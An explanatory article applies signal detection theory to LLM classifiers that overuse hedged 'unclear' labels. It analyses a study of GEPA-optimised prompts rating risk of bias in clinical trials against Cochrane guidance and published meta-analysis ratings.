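# Conservative and permissive thresholds in LLM classifiers: when prompts produce hedged "unclear" labels, and how to tell caution from miscalibration

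## Hedged labels, thresholds and gold labels

People use large language models (LLMs) as classifiers by having them read a document and return one label from a short list. Many of these tasks use three labels: a permissive label for acceptable items ("low risk", "safe", "valid"), a label for unacceptable items, and a hedged label ("unclear", "neutral", "uncertain") for items the model places in neither group. Researchers score the model's labels against gold labels, which are reference answers that usually come from people and can themselves be wrong. When a model gives the hedged label far more often than people did, its caution may be justified, or its threshold for the permissive label may be wrong.

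*Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) compares LLM ratings of 100 clinical trials with the ratings in published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials). Disagreements about randomisation were fairly rare. In a typical one, the trial report gave no detail beyond "participants were randomized" about how patients were assigned to treatments, and the human reviewer rated the trial at low risk of bias on this point while the LLM rated it unclear. Which rating is right depends on what "unclear" is supposed to mean and on how much harm a wrongly cleared trial would do.

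### How a language model becomes a classifier

The prompt restricts a general-purpose LLM to three labels, and one prompt from the study by Li and colleagues shows the usual parts. It first tells the model to judge, from the supplied evidence only, whether the investigators generated the allocation sequence adequately. It lists the allowed labels (Low, Unclear, High) and defines each by example: Low for a random number table or a computer-generated sequence, High for allocation by date of birth or by alternation, and Unclear for a report that contains only the word "randomized". It also tells the model not to infer a sound method from indirect signs such as groups of equal size. Near the end, a fallback instruction sets the answer for cases of doubt by telling the model to call anything unknown Unclear. GEPA, a prompt optimiser that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score on labelled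 examples, produced this text.

The opening case requires little judgement under this prompt, which includes a worked example of a study that is described as randomised, gives no method, and is labelled Unclear. An answer of "low" would contradict the instructions.

The software can collect the answer in two ways. In the generated form, which Li and colleagues used, the model writes its reasoning and a label, and the software keeps the label. In the scored form, the software reads the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and a person chooses the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, scored answers to factual questions by their average log-probability, (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), where L is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the answer and each term is the log-probability of one token given those before it. A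 higher average means the model assigns the answer a higher probability per token.

Researchers can set the threshold directly when a model outputs a score, but when it generates a label, they have to infer the threshold from the pattern of answers, because it depends on both the prompt's wording and the model's training. Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, could be used to adjust the threshold. In three small models, changing the temperature shifted the threshold but also changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

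### Two meanings of "unclear"

"Unclear" can mean that the document omits the necessary information, as when a report does not state how the investigators generated the sequence. A classifier can apply the label in this sense with full confidence. "Unclear" can also mean that the document gives the relevant facts but the classifier cannot decide what they amount to, in which case high confidence in the label is nearly contradictory.

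The rules for rating trials come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) tell reviewers to use "unclear risk" when a report gives too little detail about what happened. Reviewers also use it when they know what happened but not what risk of bias it carries, and when an entry does not apply to the trial. Insufficient detail is a property of the document, while not knowing the risk is closer to doubt. Even that doubt is not quite the same as a classifier being unsure, because it concerns the state of knowledge and a perfectly decisive reader would share it.

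The guidance tends to support the model's answer in the opening case. Higgins and colleagues warn that a simple statement such as "we randomly allocated" is often not enough, because authors sometimes call a trial randomised when they used a systematic rule. Yet in a fictional example from their chapter, a reviewer quotes "patients were randomly allocated", notes that earlier reports from the same investigators clearly describe random sequences, and rates the trial low risk. In a companion example, the reviewer comments "Probably not done" on the same quotation, because a similar trial by those investigators had used the phrase for alternate allocation. The judgements differ because of what the reviewer knows from outside the report, which an LLM instructed to use only the supplied evidence cannot draw on.

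Higgins and colleagues want reviewers to assess how investigators conducted a trial, and they note that it is tempting to grade the quality of reporting instead. A rule that labels every missing detail "unclear" makes this easy to do, because the label then depends on what the trial report includes.

Prompts often blur the two meanings of Unclear. The GEPA prompt requests a confidence score between 0 and 1 with the label, which should separate them, but it suggests a confidence of about 0.5 to 0.65 for the study described as randomised with no method given. If Unclear means "method not stated", the confidence should be near 1, because the omission is obvious. The score seems to reflect how much the report discloses rather than how likely the label is to be right. A prompt in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) contains the question "Is there uncertainty that leads to 'some concerns'?",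 where "some concerns" is the middle label of a newer Cochrane tool. The question doesn't specify whether the uncertainty is in the report or in the model.

Much of the dispute over cautious models arises because "unclear" can mean either "not reported" or "not sure enough to commit". A reader can check the first against the text, but the second requires someone to decide how sure the model must be before it commits to a label.

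### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute its measures and uses a jury as one example. Instructions that define "reasonable doubt" change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. The wording of a prompt might have the same effect on an LLM.

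The basic version needs two kinds of item and two answers, so for a three-label classifier the two labels other than the permissive one are treated as one. The hit rate (H) is the share of items that get the permissive label among those that should. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the share that get it among those that should not. Li and colleagues group the labels this way when they report sensitivity and specificity, so their sensitivity is H and one minus their specificity is FA.

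The theory treats each item as yielding some amount of evidence, a position on a line, and the classifier gives the permissive label when the evidence exceeds a threshold t. Deserving items yield more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that the undeserving items have mean 0, and that the deserving items have mean d′. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z for the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion back into standard-deviation units. Then FA = Φ(−t) and H = Φ(d′ − t), which gives z(FA) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

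d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Averaging them and changing the sign gives the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] = t − d′/2

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the classifier separates the two groups, and is zero when it cannot tell them apart. If the permissive label is the positive answer, a criterion c above zero means that the classifier requires more evidence to give that label than it would at the neutral midpoint, and c below zero means that it requires less. Both interpretations assume two normal distributions with equal spread.

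Here is an invented example with 100 trials that deserve "low risk" and 100 that do not.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving trials rated low risk | 77 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Undeserving trials rated low risk | 23 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| z(H) | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| z(FA) | −0.74 | −1.48 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 71.5% |

The model separates good trials from bad ones equally well under both prompts. Prompt B requires more evidence to clear a trial, so the model clears fewer trials of both kinds and its accuracy drops by 5.5 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that prompt B made the model worse at reading trials.

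Here, a classifier is conservative when it gives the permissive label less often than the gold labels or the stated penalties for error warrant, and permissive when it gives the label more often. A positive c alone does not show that prompt B is too conservative. Let a be the penalty for withholding "low risk" from a trial that deserves it, and b the penalty for granting it to one that does not. Prompt A's errors total 23a + 23b and prompt B's total 50a + 7b, so prompt B has the lower total penalty once b exceeds about 1.7a. This threshold depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that truly belong to a class. If 180 of the 200 trials deserved "low risk" and the two pairs of rates stayed the same, prompt B would have the lower total penalty only once b exceeded about 15a.

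Clearing an unclear trial is risky. Higgins and colleagues cite a study of allocation concealment, the steps that stop recruiters from knowing the next patient's assignment. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, by 41%, and those with unclear concealment by 30%. A needless "unclear" is also a problem. Reviewers often restrict their main analysis to trials at low risk, so the label can remove a sound trial from the evidence.

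In a small sample, a prompt may never clear an undeserving item, which makes FA 0 and z(FA) infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 of 100 becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.005.

Throughout, the permissive label counts as positive. Some researchers count withholding that label as positive instead, which reverses the sign of c. The new hit rate is the share of undeserving items that do not get the permissive label, 1 − FA, and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), the new d′ is z(H) − z(FA), the same as before, while the new c is ½[z(FA) + z(H)], the old c with its sign reversed. Under this convention, Prompt B would have H = 0.93, FA = 0.50, d′ = 1.48 and c = −0.74. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing a request as positive, so a lower c in their results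 means more refusals. Their average c of 0.302 for prompts that stress refusal becomes −0.302 when "go ahead" is positive.

Folding three labels into two also hides some of the hedging. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a scale with r ratings has r − 1 criteria, so low, unclear and high imply two thresholds, one on each side of "unclear". A classifier can hedge more by moving either. The models that Li and colleagues tested downgraded both low and high ratings to unclear, but a change from high to unclear leaves H and FA unchanged. It does lower coverage, the share of items on which the classifier commits to a label instead of hedging. A deeper problem is that placing two thresholds on one line assumes "unclear" lies between low and high. That assumption fits much better when the classifier is unsure than when the report omits the method.

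### Agreement with the gold labels

Studies of this kind often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after discounting the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the model and the gold label agree. pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which the model assigns that label multiplied by the share for which it is the gold label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

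For prompt A, pₒ is 0.77 and pₑ is 0.50, so κ = 0.54. For prompt B, pₒ is 0.715 and pₑ is 0.50, so κ = 0.43. Kappa falls even though d′ is the same for both prompts. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. A third prompt that cleared 93 of the deserving trials and 50 of the undeserving ones would have the same κ as prompt B, but its c would be −0.74, making it as permissive as prompt B is conservative. A reader needs the full table of model labels against gold labels to see whether most mismatches run one way, such as from low to unclear. Kappa also behaves oddly when one class dominates the gold labels, which matters with real clinical data.

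### Calibrated confidence and a well-placed threshold

"Miscalibrated" is a common complaint about over-cautious models, and it covers two faults that call for different repairs. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the answers to which a model assigns 0.8, about 80% are correct. A threshold is well placed when it turns those probabilities into labels in a way that suits the costs of error. With a and b as before, and p the probability that the item deserves the permissive label, granting the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)b and withholding it has an expected cost of pa. Granting is the cheaper option when

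p > b / (a + b)

With equal costs the cut-off is 0.5. If wrongly clearing a trial is four times as bad as wrongly withholding clearance, it is 0.8.

Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its prompt in effect demands 0.95 before it allows "low risk". The model then labels a trial at 0.9 "unclear". This threshold is right only for someone who considers a wrong clearance 19 times as bad as a wrong hedge. In principle, the reverse fault can also occur, where the threshold is a sensible 0.8 but the model reports 0.6 for items that deserve clearance nine times in ten. Both models hedge too much for a user who considers a wrong clearance four times as bad as a wrong hedge. Relaxing the standard in the prompt would fix the first model, while the second needs its probabilities corrected.

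Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can discriminate. If half the items in a set deserve the label, a classifier that reports 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the items apart. Cacioli makes this argument against expected calibration error, a common score that averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. In his tests on factual questions, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had a lower calibration error than a Mistral model, 0.089 against 0.112. But Mistral scored higher on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread, 1.97 against 1.39. Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs only a different threshold.

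That conclusion looks unreliable. Mistral's d′ fell to roughly 1.5 when he grouped the scores differently, and another measure of discrimination, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, was higher for Llama (0.773) than for Mistral (0.713). The models are also small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the ranking doesn't affect the logical point that a calibration score alone cannot show where a threshold sits.

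### Four explanations of excess hedging

When a model's labels are hedged more often than the gold labels, the cause may be the prompt, the model, the evidence or the gold labels, and more than one of these can apply to the same item.

The prompt may impose a stricter standard than the reviewers used. Under the GEPA rules, the word "randomized" alone is not enough for a "low risk" label, whichever model is used. If the prompt's wording is the cause, changing it while holding the model and the items fixed should move H and FA in the same direction and leave d′ roughly unchanged.

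The threshold may depend on the model as well as the prompt. In a study by Li and colleagues, smaller models often rated selective reporting (whether a trial reported all its planned outcomes) "unclear" where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, rated it "low". But the models used different optimised prompts, which may explain some or all of the difference.

Sometimes a classifier answers "unclear" because the evidence is missing from its input. In one pilot trial of a diet for high blood pressure, 57 of 60 participants attended the final session. The model rated the missing data "unclear" because the text did not give the reasons for the three dropouts or the groups they came from. A flow diagram in the paper gave both, but converting the PDF to plain text had removed it. Li and colleagues agreed with the human reviewers. A more permissive prompt might have produced the right label, but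 the model would still have lacked the evidence for it.

Finally, the gold labels may be lenient or noisy. In a trial of drug treatment for newborns, a hospital pharmacy held a randomisation schedule in blocks of four, but the report did not state how the schedule was generated. The published review rated the trial low risk and the model rated it unclear. On rereading, Li and colleagues agreed with the model's rating. Lenient gold labels can make a neutral classifier look conservative. Prompt A, for example, has a c of 0. In an extreme case, reviewers might have wrongly labelled a random half of the 100 undeserving trials "low risk". Those 50 trials would then count as deserving, but prompt A would rate only 23% of them low risk. With the model's answers unchanged, its measured H would drop to 0.59 while its FA stayed at 0.23, so c would rise from 0 to 0.26 and d′ would fall from 1.48 to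 0.97.

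## An optimised prompt for judging bias in clinical trials

Li and colleagues tested whether a prompt optimiser could replace manual prompt writing for bias assessment. They randomly selected 100 trials reported in English from ten meta-analyses on heart disease, metabolic disorders, women's health and paediatrics.

The published ratings, which served as gold labels, follow RoB 1, the original Cochrane tool for risk of bias. It has seven domains: random sequence generation, allocation concealment, selective reporting, blinding of participants and staff, blinding of the people who measured the outcomes, incomplete outcome data (patients who dropped out or were excluded from the analysis), and "other bias", which covers any remaining concern.

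In each setup a small model rated the trials and a second model rewrote its prompts. The Mistral pair used Mistral Small 3.1 for rating and GPT-oss-20b for rewriting, and the GPT-5 pair used GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that leaves a model's weights alone and changes only the text of its prompts. It needs a starting prompt, labelled examples, a scoring function and a budget. It uses some of the examples to find faults (the training examples) and the rest to compare prompts (the validation examples). The search then runs as follows:

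1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation example.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool to revise. At first the pool holds only the starting prompt.
3. It runs that prompt on a small batch of training examples and records the model's reasoning and answers. The scoring function returns a number for each answer and, if the user has written it that way, a comment on what went wrong.
4. The reflection model, which is the second model in each pair, reads the prompt, the recorded answers and the comments. It works out which instructions led to the errors and writes a new version.
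5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation example.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation examples.

Step 2 chooses the prompt to revise from a Pareto set. For each validation example, GEPA records which prompts score highest. It collects every prompt that leads on at least one example, removes any that another prompt dominates, and draws one at random, favouring prompts that lead on many examples. This keeps the search from revising only a single early leader, because a prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it handles a case that the others get wrong.

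Li and colleagues used the DSPy software library. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, each batch contains three examples by default, and DSPy removes any with a perfect score, so the reflection model's input shows what went wrong but little of what already worked.

For each domain, Li and colleagues prepared 18 training and 12 validation examples, split evenly among the labels low, unclear and high. Each example had a short excerpt from a trial report, a label and a written justification. They ran GEPA on its "light" budget, which allows about 428 calls to the scoring function. They ran the optimisation five times per domain with the same settings, obtained five different prompts, and tested each prompt three times on the 100 test trials.

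If the score counts correct labels, this procedure selects the prompt that matches the most validation labels, whether or not that prompt is cautious. Twelve examples are very few for setting a threshold. One changed answer moves the average by more than 8 percentage points, and two prompts with quite different thresholds could easily tie. Because the examples are split evenly between the labels, only a third of them (four) should be labelled "low", compared with 42% to 89% of the test trials, depending on the domain.

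The inputs also differed between optimisation and testing. The optimisation examples contained excerpts already chosen for relevance, whereas in the test the model received the full paper as plain text and had to find the evidence itself. When it missed a relevant sentence, a rule that assigns "unclear" to missing evidence would have produced that label even though the paper contained relevant evidence.

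Researchers can influence the threshold through the scoring function. In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Susnjak (2026), who also worked on the trial study, uses that function to set the balance between competing errors. Susnjak proposes keeping the rating criteria fixed while the optimiser rewrites the instructions around them. Those instructions can include guidance on uncertainty, so the optimiser could still move the threshold.

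For bias ratings, Susnjak suggests treating a mistake between neighbouring labels as less serious than a mistake between low and high. This would probably produce more hedging. Suppose a model gives a trial a 45% chance of being low, 20% of being unclear and 35% of being high. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, "low" is the best answer, with an expected penalty of 0.55. If the penalty for confusing low with high rises to 2 and the others stay at 1, the expected penalty is 0.20 + 2 × 0.35 = 0.90 for "low" and 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 for "unclear". Under this scoring, "unclear" beats "low" whenever the chance of "low" is below one half. Susnjak also lists a cost matrix with a separate penalty for each pair of labels, which would let researchers set a higher penalty for labelling a sound trial "unclear".

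### Rules in the optimised prompts

Li and colleagues publish three optimised prompts for sequence generation. The one from the GPT-5 pair contains the fallback instruction described earlier, "if something is unknown, call it Unclear". The Mistral pair's prompt has a table of decision rules that assigns Unclear to a random method "lacking detail or reproducibility" and to evidence that is "missing or ambiguous". The third prompt, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in a separate experiment, treats a mere mention of randomisation as "insufficient for low risk".

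Three reflection models arrived at the same rule for the bare word "randomised", probably because they shared the labelled examples and perhaps some prior knowledge of Cochrane's criteria. Li and colleagues favour the examples as the explanation. The justifications in the examples cited direct evidence, such as a random number table, and the prompts then required such evidence.

The GPT-5 pair's prompt gives the model a default label to use when in doubt, whereas Claude's prompt gives no default and tells the model to look again at the details of how the investigators generated the sequence.

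Li and colleagues describe similar requirements in other domains. For allocation concealment, the prompts emphasised envelopes that were opaque, sequentially numbered and independently administered, and the models usually answered "unclear" unless the report mentioned every safeguard. For outcome assessment, the models required details about who had measured the outcomes, whether those people were blinded, and how.

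### Agreement by domain

The table gives the published averages, with the Mistral pair first and the GPT-5 pair second in each cell. Accuracy counts exact matches over the three labels. Sensitivity is H and specificity is 1 − FA, as before.

| Domain | Gold labels: low / unclear / high | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 65 / 28 / 7 | 0.773; 0.795 | 0.795; 0.811 | 0.910; 0.888 | 0.567; 0.602 |
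| Allocation concealment | 47 / 42 / 11 | 0.563; 0.591 | 0.402; 0.457 | 0.927; 0.912 | 0.248; 0.297 |
| Blinding of participants | 42 / 28 / 30 | 0.554; 0.591 | 0.470; 0.675 | 0.981; 0.984 | 0.350; 0.390 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 55 / 21 / 24 | 0.395; 0.465 | 0.317; 0.513 | 0.945; 0.803 | 0.162; 0.191 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 71 / 13 / 16 | 0.255; 0.304 | 0.169; 0.194 | 0.908; 0.959 | 0.046; 0.107 |
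| Selective reporting | 89 / 11 / 0 | 0.473; 0.389 | 0.478; 0.387 | 0.437; 0.467 | −0.029; −0.044 |
| Other bias | 52 / 32 / 16 | 0.377; 0.300 | 0.201; 0.135 | 0.913; 0.893 | 0.080; 0.017 |

Both pairs did well only on sequence generation. In most other domains, they rarely rated a trial "low" unless the reviewers had, but they also gave other ratings to many trials that the reviewers had rated "low". Li and colleagues call this pattern a "conservatism bias". They report that the models were consistently more cautious than the reviewers, most often rating a trial "unclear" where the reviewers had chosen "low" or "high".

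These averages confirm the first half of that description better than the second. Low sensitivity shows that the models often didn't answer "low" when they should have, but not whether they answered "unclear" or "high" instead. A table of model labels against gold labels would show which, but Li and colleagues do not publish one.

We can work out part of the missing table. Of the 58 trials that should not have been labelled "low" for participant blinding, the Mistral pair avoided "low" in about 57 but gave the right label to only about 36. It therefore confused "unclear" with "high" in about 21 trials. The averages don't show how many of these were "high" trials labelled "unclear" and how many were the reverse, and Li and colleagues write that the models defaulted to "high or unclear risk" in this domain.

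### Threshold and discriminability

Converting the published rates into d′ (sensitivity) and c (decision threshold) shows that similar-looking failures have different causes. The counts of trials labelled "low" come from applying the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) to the gold labels.

| Domain | H (Mistral pair) | FA (Mistral pair) | d′ (Mistral pair) | c (Mistral pair) | Called low: Mistral pair / gold labels | d′ and c (GPT-5 pair) |
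|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.795 | 0.090 | 2.16 | 0.26 | 55 / 65 | 2.10, 0.17 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.402 | 0.073 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 23 / 47 | 1.25, 0.73 |
| Blinding of participants | 0.470 | 0.019 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 21 / 42 | 2.60, 0.85 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.317 | 0.055 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 20 / 55 | 0.88, 0.41 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.169 | 0.092 | 0.37 | 1.14 | 15 / 71 | 0.88, 1.30 |
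| Selective reporting | 0.478 | 0.563 | −0.21 | −0.05 | 49 / 89 | −0.37, 0.10 |
| Other bias | 0.201 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 1.10 | 15 / 52 | 0.14, 1.17 |

The Mistral pair's accuracy drops from 0.773 for sequence generation to 0.554 for participant blinding, but it separates low-risk trials from the rest almost as well, with d′ falling only from 2.16 to 2.00. The criterion changes much more, from 0.26 to 1.08. Of the trials the pair cleared for participant blinding, 95% had a gold label of "low". A model that ranked the trials much as the reviewers did, but set a higher threshold for calling them low risk, would produce this pattern.

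If the two-normal model holds, a neutral threshold in this domain would raise H from 0.47 to 0.84 and FA from 0.02 to 0.16. The model would then correctly clear about 35 of the 42 deserving trials instead of 20, and wrongly clear about nine of the other 58 instead of one. This change is worthwhile only if wrongly clearing a trial is less than about twice as bad as wrongly refusing to clear one. Relative to the gold labels, participant blinding is therefore mainly a threshold problem, although someone especially worried about wrong clearances might prefer the current threshold.

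The Mistral pair was also conservative on incomplete outcome data, with a criterion of 1.14. It called about 15 trials in 100 low, against 71 in the gold labels. But its d′ was only 0.37, so it barely separated the trials that reviewers had rated low from the rest, and relaxing the threshold would mostly add low ratings at random. Under the same two-normal assumptions, even the best possible threshold would beat calling every trial low by less than one trial in 100.

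Missing information is the most likely main reason, because the conversion to text removed the flow diagrams that often report dropouts, as in the blood-pressure trial discussed earlier. Li and colleagues did not rerun the models with the diagrams restored, though, so nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. The GPT-5 pair reached a d′ of 0.88 from the same kind of converted text, which might mean the text still held some usable information. But the two pairs' false-alarm rates differ by only one or two trials out of 29, so the difference in d′ is weak evidence.

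The other domains mix the two problems. Allocation concealment and blinding of outcome assessment have moderate discriminability and a high criterion. Both pairs could barely discriminate on "other bias", which is unsurprising because human reviewers also apply that category inconsistently. Selective reporting has a criterion near zero, but this means little because only 11 trials should have received a label other than "low", and the models separated them from the rest slightly worse than chance.

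All of these estimates are rough. The false-alarm rate for participant blinding corresponds to about one trial, and a second false alarm would lower d′ from 2.00 to about 1.7, though the criterion would still be about 0.95. The rates are also averages over five prompts, and d′ computed from averaged rates tends to be a little low when the prompts have different thresholds.

The prompts from different GEPA runs seem to have had different thresholds. For the Mistral pair on participant blinding, the published 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 0.314 to 0.626, while the interval for specificity runs from 0.963 to 0.999. With the false-alarm rate held at its average, the two ends of the sensitivity interval correspond to signal-detection criteria of about 1.3 and 0.9. GEPA had the same settings in every run, so part of the threshold seems to depend on which prompt the search happened to find.

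For the GPT-5 pair, the same interval is narrow, from 0.665 to 0.684. It cannot include the uncertainty from having only 42 deserving trials, which alone would give roughly ±0.14. The intervals apparently describe variation between prompts and reruns, and they understate how much the results might change with another set of trials.

### Whether the tool requires this strictness

Li and colleagues defend the strict ratings, arguing that risk-of-bias tools are meant to encourage cautious inference when a report is incomplete, and that poorly trained reviewers are sometimes too permissive. On this view, some of the disagreement comes from lenient gold labels, and the optimised prompts provide a more consistent standard than human reviewers typically do.

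Their direct evidence comes from seven disputes, one from each domain, in which they reread the trial and judged who was right. They sided with the model in six, all except the blood-pressure trial.

In three of the six, the model did not hedge. In a trial that compared yoga with educational films, the reviewers rated participant blinding "low" risk, and the model rated it "high" because everyone knew which class they were attending. In another, an investigator stayed with the women while they filled in a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the model changed the reviewers' "unclear" for outcome assessment to "high". In an exercise trial with uneven groups and selective dropout, it again changed "unclear" to "high". The model's ratings seem justified in all three, but in the last two it gave a definite label where the reviewers had hedged. The model changed "low" to "unclear" in only four of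 the seven disputes, and Li and colleagues endorse its rating in three of those.

The adjudication is also weak evidence for a general claim. Li and colleagues call the examples representative but don't describe choosing them at random, or having judges rate the trials without knowing which label came from the model. Their comments respond to the model's label and written justification. Someone who has just read a detailed argument for "unclear" may find it hard to judge the trial afresh, especially if they helped build the system.

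A better test is to compare the strict ratings with the tool's criteria, as given in the Cochrane guidance by Higgins and colleagues. These criteria support the strict ratings in some domains and contradict them in others.

The guidance supports an "unclear" rating for sequence generation when a report gives no method. For allocation concealment, its example of an unclear rating is a report that mentions envelopes without establishing that they were sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed. One of the seven disputes closely matches this example. A diet trial used opaque sealed envelopes, but the report didn't say whether they were numbered. The reviewers rated the trial low risk, but the guidance supports the model's rating of unclear.

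The optimised prompt has the most trouble with blinding. Cochrane allows a low-risk rating without blinding if reviewers judge that the lack of it was unlikely to influence the outcome. In one fictional example, a reviewer gives "low risk" for deaths from any cause because the data came from medical records. The summary of criteria that Li and colleagues used doesn't include this exception. For participants and staff, it allows a "low" rating only if investigators blinded them and the blinding was probably effective.

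That omission bears directly on the results. Li and colleagues say that reviewers frequently rated outcome assessment low risk because the measurements were objective or standardised, whereas the models answered "unclear" when there was no direct statement that the assessors were blinded. If the measurements were hard to influence, the reviewers applied the tool correctly and the models applied a stricter rule. But reviewers also make mistakes. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* found that 22% of 8,656 such ratings in *Cochrane* reviews generally departed from the guidance.

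The Cochrane criteria for incomplete data could support either a "low risk" or an "unclear" rating for the blood-pressure trial. A reviewer may rate a trial low risk if too few results are missing to change the estimated effect appreciably, which may well be true of this trial, with its three dropouts. But the criteria also give a report with no reasons for missing data as an example of "unclear", so the model's rating was defensible from the text it had.

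The gold labels look most lenient for selective reporting. Cochrane expects most trials to be rated unclear in this domain, because reviewers can seldom compare a report with its protocol, but the meta-analysts rated 89 of 100 trials low risk. Cochrane allows a low rating without a protocol when the report clearly includes every expected outcome, but warns that convincing text of this kind may be uncommon.

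Li and colleagues are not quite consistent about how to judge trials without a registered protocol. In their general discussion, they fault the smaller models for answering "unclear" when a trial had no registered protocol, because the training examples had accepted thorough reporting as enough for "low". But when they discuss a disputed label for a small yoga trial, which reported its outcomes thoroughly but mentioned no protocol, they agree with the model that the right answer is "unclear", though it was arguably wrong by the standard in their training examples.

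### Whether GEPA caused the caution

Li and colleagues attribute the models' caution largely to the optimised prompts. The prompts' wording makes this plausible, especially for sequence generation, where they include the strict rule explicitly. But Li and colleagues do not report how often the models answered low, unclear or high under the prompt that GEPA started from, so that prompt might have produced just as many "unclear" answers, or more.

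Their only comparison with other prompts uses three hand-written sets from earlier studies, labelled A, B and C. They ran these sets and new GEPA prompts, which Claude had written for Mistral Small 3.1, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Median accuracy across domains was 0.59 for GEPA, 0.49 for B, 0.42 for A and 0.38 for C. GEPA's lead over the best hand-written set was largest in sequence generation and selective reporting, at about 0.30 to 0.40.

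In sets B and C, the question is whether a trial met a standard, and the allowed answers are "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", with no "unclear" option. Li and colleagues translated "definitely yes" into low risk, "definitely no" into high risk, and both "probably" answers into "unclear".

That translation contradicts the purpose of the scale. Set B comes from Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024). *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* counted "probably yes" as low risk and "probably no" as high risk, using a modified Cochrane tool from the CLARITY group at McMaster University. The tool deliberately has no "unclear" category. Guyatt and Busse explain in *Methods Commentary* that reports often lack the information for a definitive answer but contain enough to make one answer very likely, and that an "unclear" label discards that information.

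The group had evidence that such guesses can be accurate. In *Specific instructions for estimating unclearly reported blinding status in randomized trials* (2012), Akl, Sun, Busse and colleagues had two reviewers independently classify blinding in 233 trials using this four-point scale and detailed instructions. They then contacted the trials' authors to check the answers, and 46% responded. According to Guyatt and Busse, the reviewers' "probably" answers accurately distinguished blinded from unblinded groups.

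Under the translation, a model that answered "probably yes" for a sound but briefly reported trial received no credit when the gold label was "low". The penalty was larger in the blinding domains, where the four-point tool asks about several groups of people. Li and colleagues merged those answers and rated the domain "low" only if every part was "low", so one "probably yes" among the three answers for outcome assessment was enough to make the whole domain "unclear".

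The translation doesn't always hurt the hand-written prompts. The instructions from Lai and colleagues tell the model to choose "probably no" for sequence generation when a report gives no details. RoB 1 would call such a trial unclear, so translating "probably no" into "unclear" makes sense there. But Lai and colleagues found that their models often didn't follow the instruction. In 30 of the 38 wrong ratings for sequence generation, the model gave a correct explanation, such as that the report did not describe the method, but then answered "probably yes" instead of "probably no". The models, ChatGPT and Claude as of 2023, seemed to lean towards a low-risk rating when a report used the word "random".

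This was a permissive error, the opposite of the caution that Li and colleagues describe. Their translation would hide it, because it turns both "probably yes" and "probably no" into "unclear". The translated labels no longer show where a hand-written prompt placed its threshold, and they can make a permissive prompt look hedged.

It is hard to say how much the translation changed the results. Set C comes from *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported an accuracy of at least 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median accuracy in the later comparison was 0.38. The two studies used different trials and gold labels, so the translation may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues could have measured the translation's effect by scoring "probably yes" as low and "probably no" as high, then checking whether GEPA kept its lead.

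Set A has a different problem. It was written for RoB 2, the newer Cochrane tool, so Li and colleagues had to match its domains to those of the older tool.

The comparison also produced the strongest apparent evidence that better models are less cautious. On selective reporting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an accuracy of about 0.8, while the Mistral and GPT-5 pairs stayed below 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that Claude was better at inferring adequate reporting from indirect signs. But the difference in prompts noted earlier could also explain Claude's higher accuracy, since Claude had served as the reflection model for its own set of prompts.

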